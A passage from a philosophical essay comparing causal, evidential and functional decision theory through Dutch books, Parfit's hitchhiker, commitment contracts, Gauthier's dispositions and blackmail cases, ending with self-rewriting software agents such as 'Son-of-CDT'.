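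The same method works for any act a whose two values, V(a) and U(a), differ. If V(a) is higher, the certificate pays the agent's actual winnings minus U(a). If V(a) is lower, it pays U(a) minus her winnings. She values the certificate at P(a) × |V(a) − U(a)| before the decision and at nothing at the moment of choice.

An agent who foresees that she will sell the certificate at a loss has no reason to buy it. In the first version, Demski avoided this problem by offering the second deal whether or not the agent had accepted the first. The bookmaker can do the same here by offering $1 to anyone who will issue such a certificate. The agent will accept this offer when she makes her choice, whether or not she already holds a certificate, so buying one beforehand still looks worth $245,000 to her.

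If the agent is certain that she will take both boxes, however, the certificate is worthless to her and she won't pay $2 for it. The amount a bookmaker can take shrinks with the probability of the act. This greatly weakens the argument in Newcomb's problem, where a committed causalist knows what she will do. The argument is more threatening to CDT in Death in Damascus, where the theory leaves the traveler unsure which city she will choose.

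Demski defends the assumption by arguing that real agents are rarely certain of their own acts. CDT is also supposed to advise people who may not follow it. The uncertainty could also come from a rule that makes the agent occasionally try each act at random, as some learning programs do. One reply is that such an agent wouldn't lose money. She values the certificate because a random process may override her choice, but in those cases she doesn't choose whether to sell. When her intended act goes through, the certificate she sells is worthless anyway. Demski accepts that this agent escapes the Dutch book, but objects that CDT would recommend the losing trade if she could make it. This objection is weaker because no bookmaker can take money from her.

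Another objection to the first version concerns an agent who would take the worse of two paths only if a cosmic ray disrupted her thinking. Taking that path would suggest that a ray had struck her, which would be terrible news, so the path's causal and evidential values differ greatly. But if a bet made the path attractive, she would have an ordinary reason to take it, and taking it would no longer suggest a ray strike. Demski replies that the bookmaker can make the bets too small to affect her choice. Another commenter suggests that an agent who treats being about to act as evidence might never finish deliberating.

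Demski concludes only that causal and evidential expectations should agree for any act the agent might perform, not that EDT is correct. Demski is also unsure how much weight a Dutch book deserves, because both theories can make an agent's earlier and later preferences conflict.

### Does a certain loss show irrationality?

Ahmed argues that causalists violate the principle behind their own rejection of one-boxing. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he attributes to them the principle that an option is irrational if the agent knows that some identifiable alternative would have left her better off in her situation. He assumes that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices must also accept it for series of choices. In his insurance game, a causalist violates the extended principle because she knowingly makes a series of choices that leaves her worse off than another series would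 have.

The argument's weak point is the step from single choices to series. Hedden (2013) argues in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* that an agent's options at a given time are only the decisions she can make then. On his view, norms of rationality apply to each decision, and she can't be at fault for taking a series of acts because the series isn't a further option. In Ahmed's Insurance, the agent can't decide about the bet while she is choosing the boxes. A causalist can therefore apply the principle to each decision and deny that it applies to the pair.

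Hedden supports this with cases in which a series of choices turns out badly even though each choice seems reasonable. In one, from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to a woman one at a time. She goes to hell if she eats infinitely many and to heaven otherwise, and apart from that she wants as much apple as possible. No single slice changes whether the total is finite or infinite, so eating each slice is better than refusing it, and she eats them all and goes to hell. Philosophers have been reluctant to conclude that her preferences are irrational.

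Other losing patterns do involve irrational preferences, but Hedden thinks we need a separate argument to show this. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple is open to a money pump. Hedden suggests that these preferences are irrational because no one can have more reason to want each pie than the next all the way around the circle. The causalist's preferences among Gallow's boxes also form a circle, but unlike the pie-lover, she can reply that her beliefs about what the boxes contain change with the choice she faces.

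It is also unclear whether inconsistency over time counts against CDT in particular. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions about belief that support this charge against CDT and EDT imply that every decision theory satisfying two attractive postulates is inconsistent over time. A causalist can fairly ask her critics which postulate they would give up.

These arguments make it hard to treat a guaranteed loss over time as proof that a theory is false. The agent still loses money, though, and the arguments are less convincing when her earlier and later selves agree that another plan was better. Hedden's defense also covers only agents who can't commit to a plan or don't believe they can. If an agent knows she will carry out whatever plan she adopts, adopting a plan is one of her current options, and she is irrational if she doesn't adopt one that avoids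 the loss.

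## Parfit's hitchhiker: outside commitments and contracts

An agent who can't rely on herself to carry out a plan may be able to give someone else the power to hold her to it, for example by signing a contract. A causalist can then blame some of the agent's losses on the lack of a contract rather than on causal decision theory. Parfit's hitchhiker, a story about a ride out of the desert, is the best-known test of this defense.

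In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward for a ride home, but he can't pay until they arrive. Parfit never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would only cost him money, so he knows that he would break his promise. He can't lie convincingly, so the stranger can tell, and leaves him there for the night.

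In Arbital's online reference article *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the stakes are higher because the traveler is dying of thirst. The driver is an expert at reading faces, and he will take her to town only if she can honestly say that she will give him $1,000 from a cash machine when they get there. He doesn't want the trouble of taking her to small claims court.

If the traveler is selfish and follows CDT, she dies. Once in town, she will be safe whether or not she pays, so she will keep her $1,000. She can predict this in the desert, and the driver sees it in her face and leaves her there. If she values her life at $1,000,000, someone who would have paid ends up $999,000 better off than she does. Even if the driver judges people correctly only 60% of the time, travelers who would pay still do better, averaging 0.6 × $999,000 = $599,400, compared with 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $400,000 for those who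 would not.

Nobody takes the traveler's money, so this case isn't exploitation. But it is harder to dismiss as a mere oddity than Newcomb's problem, because the driver has an ordinary motive. He wants his fare, and like anyone who lends money or works before being paid, he worries that he won't get what he is owed.

Parfit rejects the suggestion that the traveler decide in the desert to pay, replying that he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. This is a difficulty for a selfish causalist. A traveler who cared more about keeping her word than about $1,000 could decide to pay, and CDT would tell her to pay, since it doesn't require anyone to be selfish.

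### A penalty for not paying

She can sign a contract. Suppose it says that if she doesn't pay the $1,000 fare in town, she must pay a $2,000 penalty instead.

| In town | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| She pays the fare | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| She refuses | $0 | −$2,000 |

With the contract, she follows CDT at every step and survives. Paying is the best act under CDT, because refusing would now cause her to lose another $1,000. She knows this in the desert, so she can honestly say that she will pay. Signing is also the best act, since it causes the driver to believe her and is worth $999,000 more to her than staying where she is.

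The penalty needs to be higher than the fare because she may doubt that anyone will collect it. If she thinks there is a chance e that she will have to pay it, she pays the fare only if e × $2,000 is more than $1,000, so e must be above one half. A high penalty also gives the driver a reason to enforce the contract. If a day in court costs him $1,500, he won't sue for the $1,000 fare, but he will sue for $2,000.

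A causalist could use the same contract to commit herself to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor examines her. CDT recommends doing so, a point Oesterheld and Conitzer trace to James Joyce's 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, among other works. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she would pay up to $979,000 for the commitment. A $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes would be enough to hold her to it, because the second box contains only $1,000.

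Philosophers often mean something stronger by binding oneself. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes it as turning one's future self into an automaton that executes a plan without deciding anything further. He accepts that a rational agent might end up taking one box this way, but denies that she could rationally decide to take it. A contract with a penalty avoids this complication, since the agent still decides, and she takes one box because the contract has changed what she would get from taking two.

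### Is it enough to blame the missing contract?

If CDT recommends signing such contracts whenever they are available, the lack of a contract seems to cause the traveler's death. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne said the same about the woman in their story of Satan's apple, who eats every slice. She could have saved herself by committing to stop somewhere, and they concluded that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind."

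Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, generalizes this thought into the principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He then argues that the principle is false. An agent who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision problem, and doing well in it doesn't rebut a complaint about the original one. Being omniscient would also help her, but nobody thinks we should ignore a theory's bad results for agents who aren't omniscient.

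The principle would be more plausible if no theory could save an agent without a binding device. Meacham shows that some can. In what he calls cohesive decision theory, the agent evaluates complete strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem she might face. The value of a strategy s is

C(s) = Σᵢ P₀(wᵢ : s) · u₀(wᵢ)

where the wᵢ are the ways the world might be, P₀(wᵢ : s) is her initial confidence in wᵢ on the supposition that she follows s, and u₀ gives her initial values. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. Like policy-CDT, the theory has her act as she would have bound herself to act, but it goes back to the beliefs she started with. From that standpoint, a strategy of paying drivers who rescue her leads to a $1,000 bill, and a strategy of refusing leads to death in the desert. So she pays in town without a contract.

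Meacham admits such theories also have odd results. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under cohesive decision theory she should go to the bar.

I think Meacham is right that the missing contract can't fully explain the traveler's death. She dies because she has no contract and because she wouldn't pay without one. A causalist can defend not paying by insisting that it would be irrational to pay $1,000 for a ride the traveler has already had. But this defends the choice itself, and the fact that a contract would have helped adds little to that defense.

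### Deciding early

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causalists should take one box even without a contract. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976 but came to find the standard reply to "why aren't you rich?" self-pitying. "This must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality," he writes.

He begins with a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The reward doesn't depend on whether she drinks it. By noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't intend to. The hitchhiker has the same problem, because she needs to intend now to do something she will have no reason to do later.

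Spohn answers by separating the decision from the act. If the woman decides only at noon, her decision can't affect the scanner's reading, and she shouldn't drink. But if she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the reading and the drinking, so she should decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. Spohn uses "decide" in a strong sense that includes refusing to reconsider.

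Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the agent decides before the prediction, her decision causes both the prediction and her choice of boxes. Deciding to take one box is then much better by causal standards, without backward causation. Spohn considers this a version of CDT because he still ignores correlations that don't come from the decision. If a gene caused both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking were harmless, he would advise people who want to smoke to do so.

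Most people in Newcomb's problem hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that a rational person may nevertheless have been committed to taking one box all along, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account, and it does seem weak. A person who finds that she wasn't already committed still has no causal reason to take one box now, and if she finds that she was, she has nothing left to decide.

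Spohn's account fits the hitchhiker better, because she has time to decide before the driver reads her face. But it helps her only if she won't reconsider in town. If she will, she faces a second decision there, and CDT recommends keeping the money. An early decision of the kind Spohn describes can therefore replace a contract for someone with a strong enough will, but someone with a weaker will would first have to change her character.

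### What a device needs

A commitment device of any kind, whether a contract or a firm resolution, protects a causalist only if it meets five conditions:

1. It must be available. There may be no paper in the desert and no court in the town. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people can't simply commit themselves to any course of action they like.
2. She must be able to use it before the other party makes his prediction. If Newcomb's predictor made his forecast before she was born, no contract of hers can put the million in the box.
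3. The other party must be able to detect it, directly or through its effect on her. The driver needn't read the contract if he can see from her face that she expects to pay.
4. It must still hold when the time comes. A penalty that no one will collect leaves her with no reason to pay.
5. It must cost less than it saves. This includes the cost of devices that she buys and never needs.

The second condition applies to losses that depend on a prediction. A later commitment can still prevent losses that result from an agent's own changes of mind. In Reed Richter's version of Death in Damascus, which Meacham discusses, a man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, and chooses his direction one step at a time. Jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, five hours from now. As he walks toward one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting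 there, so he turns around, and he keeps doing this until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. If he could bind himself to keep walking one way, he would spare himself four miserable hours, although Death would probably still find him.

An agent often won't know in advance which predictors she will meet. Schwarz argues that responding to this uncertainty with a general commitment to do well in all such cases could backfire. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has investigated what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and nothing if she would take one. Everyone should take both boxes now, but people who have committed to one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think that an agent is more likely to face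 one of these problems than the other.

A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that people reward trustworthiness all the time and hardly ever punish it. Schwarz replied that everyday cases look like Newcomb's problem only if we assume that people care about nothing but money or pleasure, but they also care about integrity and reputation. The reader seems right that reward is more common than punishment, at least when the commitment is to keeping promises. A traveler who signs a contract with a particular driver doesn't have to guess, because she already knows what he will reward.

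### Who keeps the gain

The traveler's contract is cheap because the driver asks for only $1,000. He is the only driver, so he could ask for more, and she would still be better off signing if she could pay the sum and valued it less than her life. Shavell's *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention* (2007) studies agreements in which someone in great need accepts very bad terms. In a 1923 case, a towboat came upon a helpless barge. The towboat's master agreed to tow it for $15,000, although the normal rate was $500 to $600 a day, the weather wasn't dangerous and the job would take about a day.

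Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such prices. Giberson, in *More on Unconscionability and Price Gouging Law*, describes a case by the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg that closely resembles the hitchhiker's. A traveler dying in the desert promises a passer-by an enormous sum for a rescue, gets home and refuses to pay. Eisenberg thinks classic contract law would make the traveler pay in full, but a court should award the rescuer only part of the sum. Limits like this help travelers as long as rescuers still stop. Shavell warns that if the law allows a rescuer less than it costs to save a ship, the rescuer won't attempt it and the ship may be lost. Similarly, a court's power to cut the fare can make a driver less willing to rescue the hitchhiker in return for her promise.

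Shavell also distinguishes needs that arise by accident from needs that the other party deliberately created. If bad weather disables a ship, he thinks people should be free to agree on a rescue, with courts controlling only the price. But if someone created the need to profit from it, he thinks courts should void the agreement whatever the price, so that nobody has a reason to create such needs.

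The driver didn't strand the traveler, so even if he charges her almost everything her life is worth to her, she is better off for having met him. The seller who charges $0.20 not to offer his two boxes is different, because the buyer needs protection only from his own offer. She loses $0.25 on average if she refuses to pay him, so he could charge her almost that much. If nobody else can protect her, this defense of CDT advises her to pay him, which replaces an average loss with a slightly smaller certain one. She does better if she can get protection elsewhere, such as from a friend who will hold her money until the offer expires, or from several sellers whose competition lowers the price.

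### Before or after the seller's prediction

Much also depends on timing in the two-box offer. As in the opt-out version, the seller predicts on Sunday and sells the boxes on Tuesday. But suppose now that the buyer can bind herself for free, and that the seller is just as good at predicting buyers who have done so.

If she binds herself on Saturday, her commitment will affect Sunday's prediction. She would then lose 25 cents on average by committing to buy either box, so under CDT she should commit to buying nothing.

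The boxes are already full or empty on Monday, and her commitment can't change that. As in the original offer, buying one of them looks like a gain of at least 50 cents, so under CDT she should commit to buying it.

| When she can bind herself | What CDT recommends | Her average result |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | Commit to buying nothing | $0 |
| Monday | Commit to buying a box | −$0.25 |
| Never | Buy a box on Tuesday | −$0.25 |

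A device that comes too late can even make her more exploitable. Suppose someone offers on Monday to bind her, for a fee, to the box that looks better. If she stays unbound, she expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday, because on Monday she still treats Tuesday's choice as evidence about the boxes. But she is choosing on Monday whether to bind herself, so she ignores what that choice indicates about the boxes and expects to gain 50 cents or more from being bound, before the fee. She would therefore pay up to 75 cents for the device. If it costs 70 cents, she loses 95 cents on average, nearly four times what she would have lost without it.

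The buyer has to bind herself while her commitment can still affect the information the seller uses, not merely before he makes his prediction. If he relies on a brain scan from Friday, she will still commit to a box on Saturday, because by then it is too late to affect the scan.

### Evidentialists also need contracts

An evidentialist can refuse the two boxes on Tuesday without a commitment device, but she needs one in Parfit's hitchhiker. Arbital explains that once she can see she is in town, paying the driver gives her no further evidence that she is there. Like a causal decision theorist, she would keep the $1,000, so the driver leaves her in the desert unless she signs a contract to pay.

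Arbital compares the hitchhiker's situation to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where being safe in town corresponds to seeing the million. Gibbard and Harper had earlier used transparent boxes to answer the argument from riches. Evidentialists also take both boxes in that version and nearly always find only $1,000, while people who would take one box whatever they saw nearly always get the million.

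An evidentialist does better if she can bind herself, and she has longer to do so than a causalist. She can wait until just before she looks at the boxes, even if the predictor filled them years ago. Meacham points out that if we excuse every loss that a binding device would have prevented, we must excuse the evidentialist's losses with the transparent boxes. We must also excuse her losses in Arntzenius's baseball bets, because she could have bound herself to bet on the Yankees before hearing whether she would win. But if Newcomb's predictor made his forecast before the players were born, a causalist who can bind herself still ends up with $1,000, so her loss isn't due to the lack of a device.

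## The robber and the pill: rational dispositions and rational acts

An agent with no contract to hold her to a plan can try to change herself instead. Parfit describes a man who does this when a robber orders him to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one until he does. If the man hands over his gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family, because they could give the police his car's number. If the man ignores the threat, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he means it. The man remembers reading *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, and swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He now begs the robber to kill the children he loves, and when the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only run away.

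It was rational for the man to take the drug, because nothing else gave his family a better chance. His acts under its influence are not rational, and he might hurt his children before the police arrive. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality." He uses it to defend the Self-interest Theory, according to which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. On this theory, the man should put himself in a state where he will act irrationally by the theory's own standard. Parfit doesn't count this against the theory, since the man should take the drug on any plausible theory of rationality.

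### A disposition that costs money

Causalists can defend two-boxing in the same way. Suppose that a pill gives people a firm disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Under CDT, an agent should take the pill before the predictor examines her, just as she should sign a contract to take one box. Once he has filled the boxes, the pill can only lose her $1,000, so under CDT she should not take it. She can therefore admit that her disposition to take both boxes has cost her a fortune and still deny that taking them is a mistake.

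In 1997 the philosopher Eric Barnes agreed that taking both boxes is the rational act, but argued that rational agents will usually take only one, because they will have rationally adopted the disposition to do so. They get rich by acting irrationally at the end, much as Parfit's man protects his family by going mad. This applies only to people who could adopt the disposition before the prediction was made.

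### Judging an act by the disposition behind it

David Gauthier thought that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts it leads to. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever will benefit her most. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she would gain by cheating.

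Suppose that keeping a promise costs $10 and brings the other person $30. Two constrained maximizers who exchange promises gain $20 each. A straightforward maximizer gains $30 if she fools her partner, but if her partner sees through her, there is no deal and she gains nothing. If the chance of being seen through is t, she averages 30(1 − t), which is less than $20 when t is above one third. Gauthier thought people were translucent, meaning that others can often tell what they intend, and so he thought constrained maximization was the better disposition. He concluded that it is rational to keep a promise even when one could safely break it. By 1989 he was applying the idea to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and held that it is rational to take the million and leave the visible $1,000.

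Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's theory in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. He evaluates dispositions from what he calls a critical point, which in Newcomb's problem he places before the agent's visit to the predictor, when her disposition can still affect what goes into the box. He doesn't think intuitions about cases give us a strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT, but he argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people ordinarily use the notion of rationality. That seems most plausible when people are deciding which habits to teach their children, and less plausible when they are advising someone whose boxes are already full or empty.

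### The coconut

Parfit's main counterexample to Gauthier takes place on a desert island, where two people can each see what the other is disposed to do. One of them, who always carries out his threats, uses a bomb to make the other his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This works until the man with the bomb has a memory lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the former slave to acquire this disposition but not to act on it.

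Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, traces Gauthier's several attempts to deal with the case. Gauthier first held that acting on a disposition is rational if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. He accepted that this meant refusing the coconut. He later added that one must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition was beneficial. On this revised view, the former slave may hand over the coconut, since his disposition is about to kill him.

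In response, Parfit changes the story so that the disposition saved the man's life some time ago and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has made his life go better on the whole, so under the revised view he should refuse and die within sight of his rescuers. Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that having the disposition is still making the agent's life go better when she acts. But then he could no longer show that it is always rational to keep promises, because being trustworthy helps people while others are deciding whether to deal with them but can be purely a burden when the time comes to keep their word.

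Causalists also get most of what they want from this last version. Parfit's hitchhiker gains nothing more from her disposition to pay once she is in town, and neither does the player from a disposition to take only one box once the predictor has filled them. The hitchhiker could therefore rationally keep her money, and the player could rationally take both boxes.

The robbery is also a problem for Gauthier. He replied that the man's crazy behavior is rational on any view, because it convinces the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore adds that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. If the man now burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he gains nothing. Gauthier's theory still implies that burning them is rational, because the act results from a disposition that is good for him to have.

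Gauthier also argued more generally that the correct theory of practical rationality is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it (as reported in MacIntosh 2022, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*). Parfit objects that a belief can be useful without being true. A demon might reward people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie. This belief would then be useful, but it would still be false.

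These examples make a convincing case against the general rule that an act is rational if it comes from a good disposition. They don't settle Newcomb's problem, because evidentialists don't need that rule to justify taking one box.

### Can a clear-headed agent keep them apart?

Parfit's man can do what he would normally think irrational because the drug stops him from thinking clearly. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person earns a large reward by intending at midnight to drink a toxin the next day. Kavka ruled out hypnosis and side bets, so this person has no such help and has to form the intention by ordinary reflection.

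On the causalist's distinction, it is rational to intend to drink but not to drink. But if she understands this at midnight, she will expect not to drink. It is hard to see how she could then intend to drink, and without the intention she gets no money.

Gauthier used the same connection in his work on nuclear deterrence. MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* that Gauthier's arguments concern situations in which an agent benefits from intending an act but not from doing it. A country may be able to prevent an attack by intending to retaliate, although retaliation would be pointless and suicidal once deterrence had failed. Gauthier thought that nobody could form the intention while believing that retaliation would be irrational. Since he also thought that forming it could be rational, he concluded that retaliating could be rational too.

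David Lewis agreed with Gauthier that it can be rational to intend to retaliate, but denied that it is rational to retaliate. Gauthier answered that we can't consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit replied that a policy of deterrence requires only the intention. Retaliation does nothing to make the policy succeed, so we can regard it as an unwelcome side effect, like the nausea that comes with a useful medicine.

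Parfit's reply shows that the distinction is coherent, but the toxin puzzle suggests that a clear-headed agent may be unable to take advantage of it. Parfit allows that a disposition may be harder to acquire if one thinks acting on it would be irrational, and that one might need drugs or hypnosis. Acquiring it might be easier for someone who believed Gauthier's theory, but people can't easily make themselves believe a theory only because believing it would benefit them.

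To stay disposed to take one box, Barnes's rational agents must somehow not be moved by the thought that taking both would bring them another $1,000. Richard Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, says that a two-boxer doesn't envy the one-boxer's choice. She would like to have the one-boxer's disposition while the predictor fills the boxes, and then take both. But a good predictor would notice that she was going to switch. Someone who is sure to take both boxes when the time comes only appears to have the disposition to take one.

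### Settling a pattern of behavior

Functional decision theory tells an agent to ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. It is supposed to make pills and drugs unnecessary, because agents who follow it, Yudkowsky and Soares say, "can simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly." In their view, an agent's reasoning settles what her procedure does in every situation of the same kind, including in the mind of anyone who has modeled it accurately. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, states the underlying assumption that a decision procedure gives the same answer whenever and wherever it faces an identical problem. If that is right, an agent with a one-boxing procedure cannot use it to take two boxes.

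Yudkowsky and Soares use this to answer the claim that the predictor rewards a disposition and not a choice. They write that an agent has a say in what she does even if she has none in which procedure she runs.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report published on his blog, finds some of functional decision theory's advice insane. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not perfect, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will ever happen to her again. The theory tells her to refuse, because blackmailers seldom approach people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill similarly objects that the theory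 sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another.

The value of a disposition to refuse depends on how often blackmailers make mistakes. Suppose exposure costs the victim $1,000,000, and a blackmailer approaches everyone she expects to pay and is wrong with probability e. People who would refuse lose e × $1,000,000 on average, while people who would pay lose (1 − e) times the demand. If the demand is $1, refusers do better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. If it is $50,000 and she is wrong 1% of the time, refusers lose $10,000 on average and payers lose $49,500. Schwarz's example therefore needs a blackmailer who is almost never wrong, but larger demands make refusal the better disposition even when the blackmailer is much less reliable.

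Schwarz accepts that selfish people might do better over their lifetimes if they followed functional decision theory, but he denies that this is the right test. Among people already facing a blackmailer, the ones who pay do better, and he would rather compare theories across a wide range of problems, regardless of how people got into them. He admits that he can't prove this from premises his opponents would accept.

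He also gives an example in which he thinks followers of functional decision theory do worse by any reasonable measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory recommends that he have children, and he is miserable. A causalist in the same position would not have children and would be happier.

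Readers of the blog defended the theory. One pointed out that a perfect blackmailer would never approach anyone who was going to refuse, so the situation Schwarz describes could not arise. Schwarz answered that his examples allow for mistakes. Another reply was that the person considering the demand may exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, as she works out what the real victim would do. This resembles Neal's argument that a player in Newcomb's problem might be a simulation. Schwarz responded that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

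Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that an agent facing a good predictor is unlikely to have a disposition she won't act on. A causalist can agree that if she refuses, the blackmailer probably expected her to, and still ask what refusing will cause now that the demand has arrived. The two sides disagree about whether her reasoning determines the blackmailer's prediction as well as her act, and a match between the prediction and the act doesn't show which side is right.

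### When the losing act is a purchase

The distinction between dispositions and acts defends causal decision theory better in some cases than in others. To see where it works, we can hold fixed what the other party has already done and ask how the causalist would have fared if she had acted differently. The table assumes that the other party predicts perfectly.

| | What the causalist does | If she had acted differently |
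|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes and gets $1,000 | She would have got nothing |
| Blackmail for $50,000 | Pays $50,000 | She would have lost $1,000,000 |
| The Adversarial Offer | Buys an empty box and loses $1 | She would have lost nothing by declining |

In Newcomb's problem and the blackmail case, the causalist is worse off because the other party detected her disposition, and she then makes the best of what is left. The same is true of the hitchhiker, whose driver leaves her in the desert before she has a chance to refuse to pay. In these cases, a causalist can consistently regret her disposition and defend her act.

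In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer keeps her dollar if she walks away, even if the seller has predicted that she will choose box 1. She loses it only by buying a box, as CDT recommends, so she can't blame the loss on her disposition and call the act harmless.

She can still say that the purchase looked profitable because she didn't know which box was empty. This is the old reply about how to calculate an expectation, and the distinction between rational dispositions and rational acts adds nothing to it. She might also point to the people who refuse to buy. The seller has foreseen their refusal and filled both boxes, so each of them passes up $2, much as a one-boxer passes up $1,000. The distinction does apply to them, because refusing is a good disposition to have and CDT counts each refusal as a mistake. A causalist can therefore use it to explain why she criticizes the refusers, but not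 to defend the buyers.

The opt-out offer, in which the buyer pays $0.20 on Monday so that the seller won't offer her the boxes on Tuesday, is a mixed case. Her payment is sensible given that she is disposed to buy on Tuesday. But that purchase loses money on average, so this excuse for the payment is only as good as her excuse for the purchase.

Schwarz suggests another way to protect causalists, by changing what they care about. A proud person who would rather be exposed than give in to a blackmailer has a good causal reason to refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. To build a successful agent, Schwarz would make it a causalist that cares what happens to others. Changing what an agent cares about also avoids the difficulty in the toxin puzzle, because the proud person wants to refuse when the time comes. It is less reliable against the seller of the two boxes. A buyer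 who dislikes dealing with him enough to give up $2 to avoid it will turn down his original offer. But he can promise a larger prize in the boxes, and if he predicts perfectly, the promise costs him nothing, because the box she buys is always empty.

Even where the distinction fits, the agent still suffers the losses it excuses. On Parfit's island, the slave does better by giving in each time his master threatens to set off the bomb, and the master can repeat the threat every day. The only limit on his demands is that the slave's life must remain worth living. CDT recommends that the slave become someone who ignores threats, since that would cause his master to stop making them. But if he stays clear-headed, he will know that CDT still recommends giving in to any threat that does come.

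## Software agents that rewrite themselves and read each other's code

A program that can edit its own code can delete the rule that makes it give in to threats and run the new version from then on, which the slave on Parfit's island could not do. It can therefore bind itself at any time with almost no effort, so the main remaining difficulty is whether it does so before other people make their predictions.

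### Why a causal agent would replace its own theory

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine a program that will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| It defects | 3 | 1 |

Once the copy exists, neither program can affect what the other does. If p is the chance that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. CDT therefore recommends defecting. The two programs are identical, so both defect and each gets 1.

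Before the copying, the program can still affect both players, because the copy will have whatever code the program has when it is copied. If the program rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, each will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite. Just after the copying, CDT recommends against the rewrite. The program's goals are the same at both times, but it can no longer change the other player. Soares and Fallenstein generalize from this case that whenever a causal agent is about to face a problem in which CDT does badly, CDT recommends that it first stop using CDT.

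Suppose the agent chooses its replacement at 7 a.m. It compares the candidates by what each would cause from then on. As with a pill or a contract, a successor that takes one box in Newcomb's problem helps only if the predictor has not yet scanned the agent's code. The best successor by causal standards therefore takes account of predictions that others make from its code after 7 a.m. and ignores any correlation that formed earlier. Decision theorists who write about AI call this successor "Son-of-CDT." The results below assume a perfect predictor who can also foresee the rewrite.

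| | He scanned the code at 6 a.m. | He scans the code at 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that keeps CDT | Takes both boxes, gets $1,000 | Takes both boxes, gets $1,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | Takes both boxes, gets $1,000 | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |
| Functional decision theory | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |

The same applies to the seller with two boxes, who can most easily exploit programs whose code he can read. The successor refuses to buy if he predicts its choice from the new code, but if he uses last night's backup of the old code, it buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

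How the agent rewrites itself also depends on the situations it expects to face. If it expected someone to pay a fortune to followers of "alphabetical decision theory," CDT would recommend adopting that theory.

Functional decision theory gives an agent less reason to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a follower of their theory who is holding a blackmail letter and could switch to CDT for long enough to pay. She doesn't want to, because she thinks an algorithm that would switch would attract more blackmail. As far as they know, their theory never recommends replacing itself in problems that are fair in their sense.

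### A blackmailer with the original code

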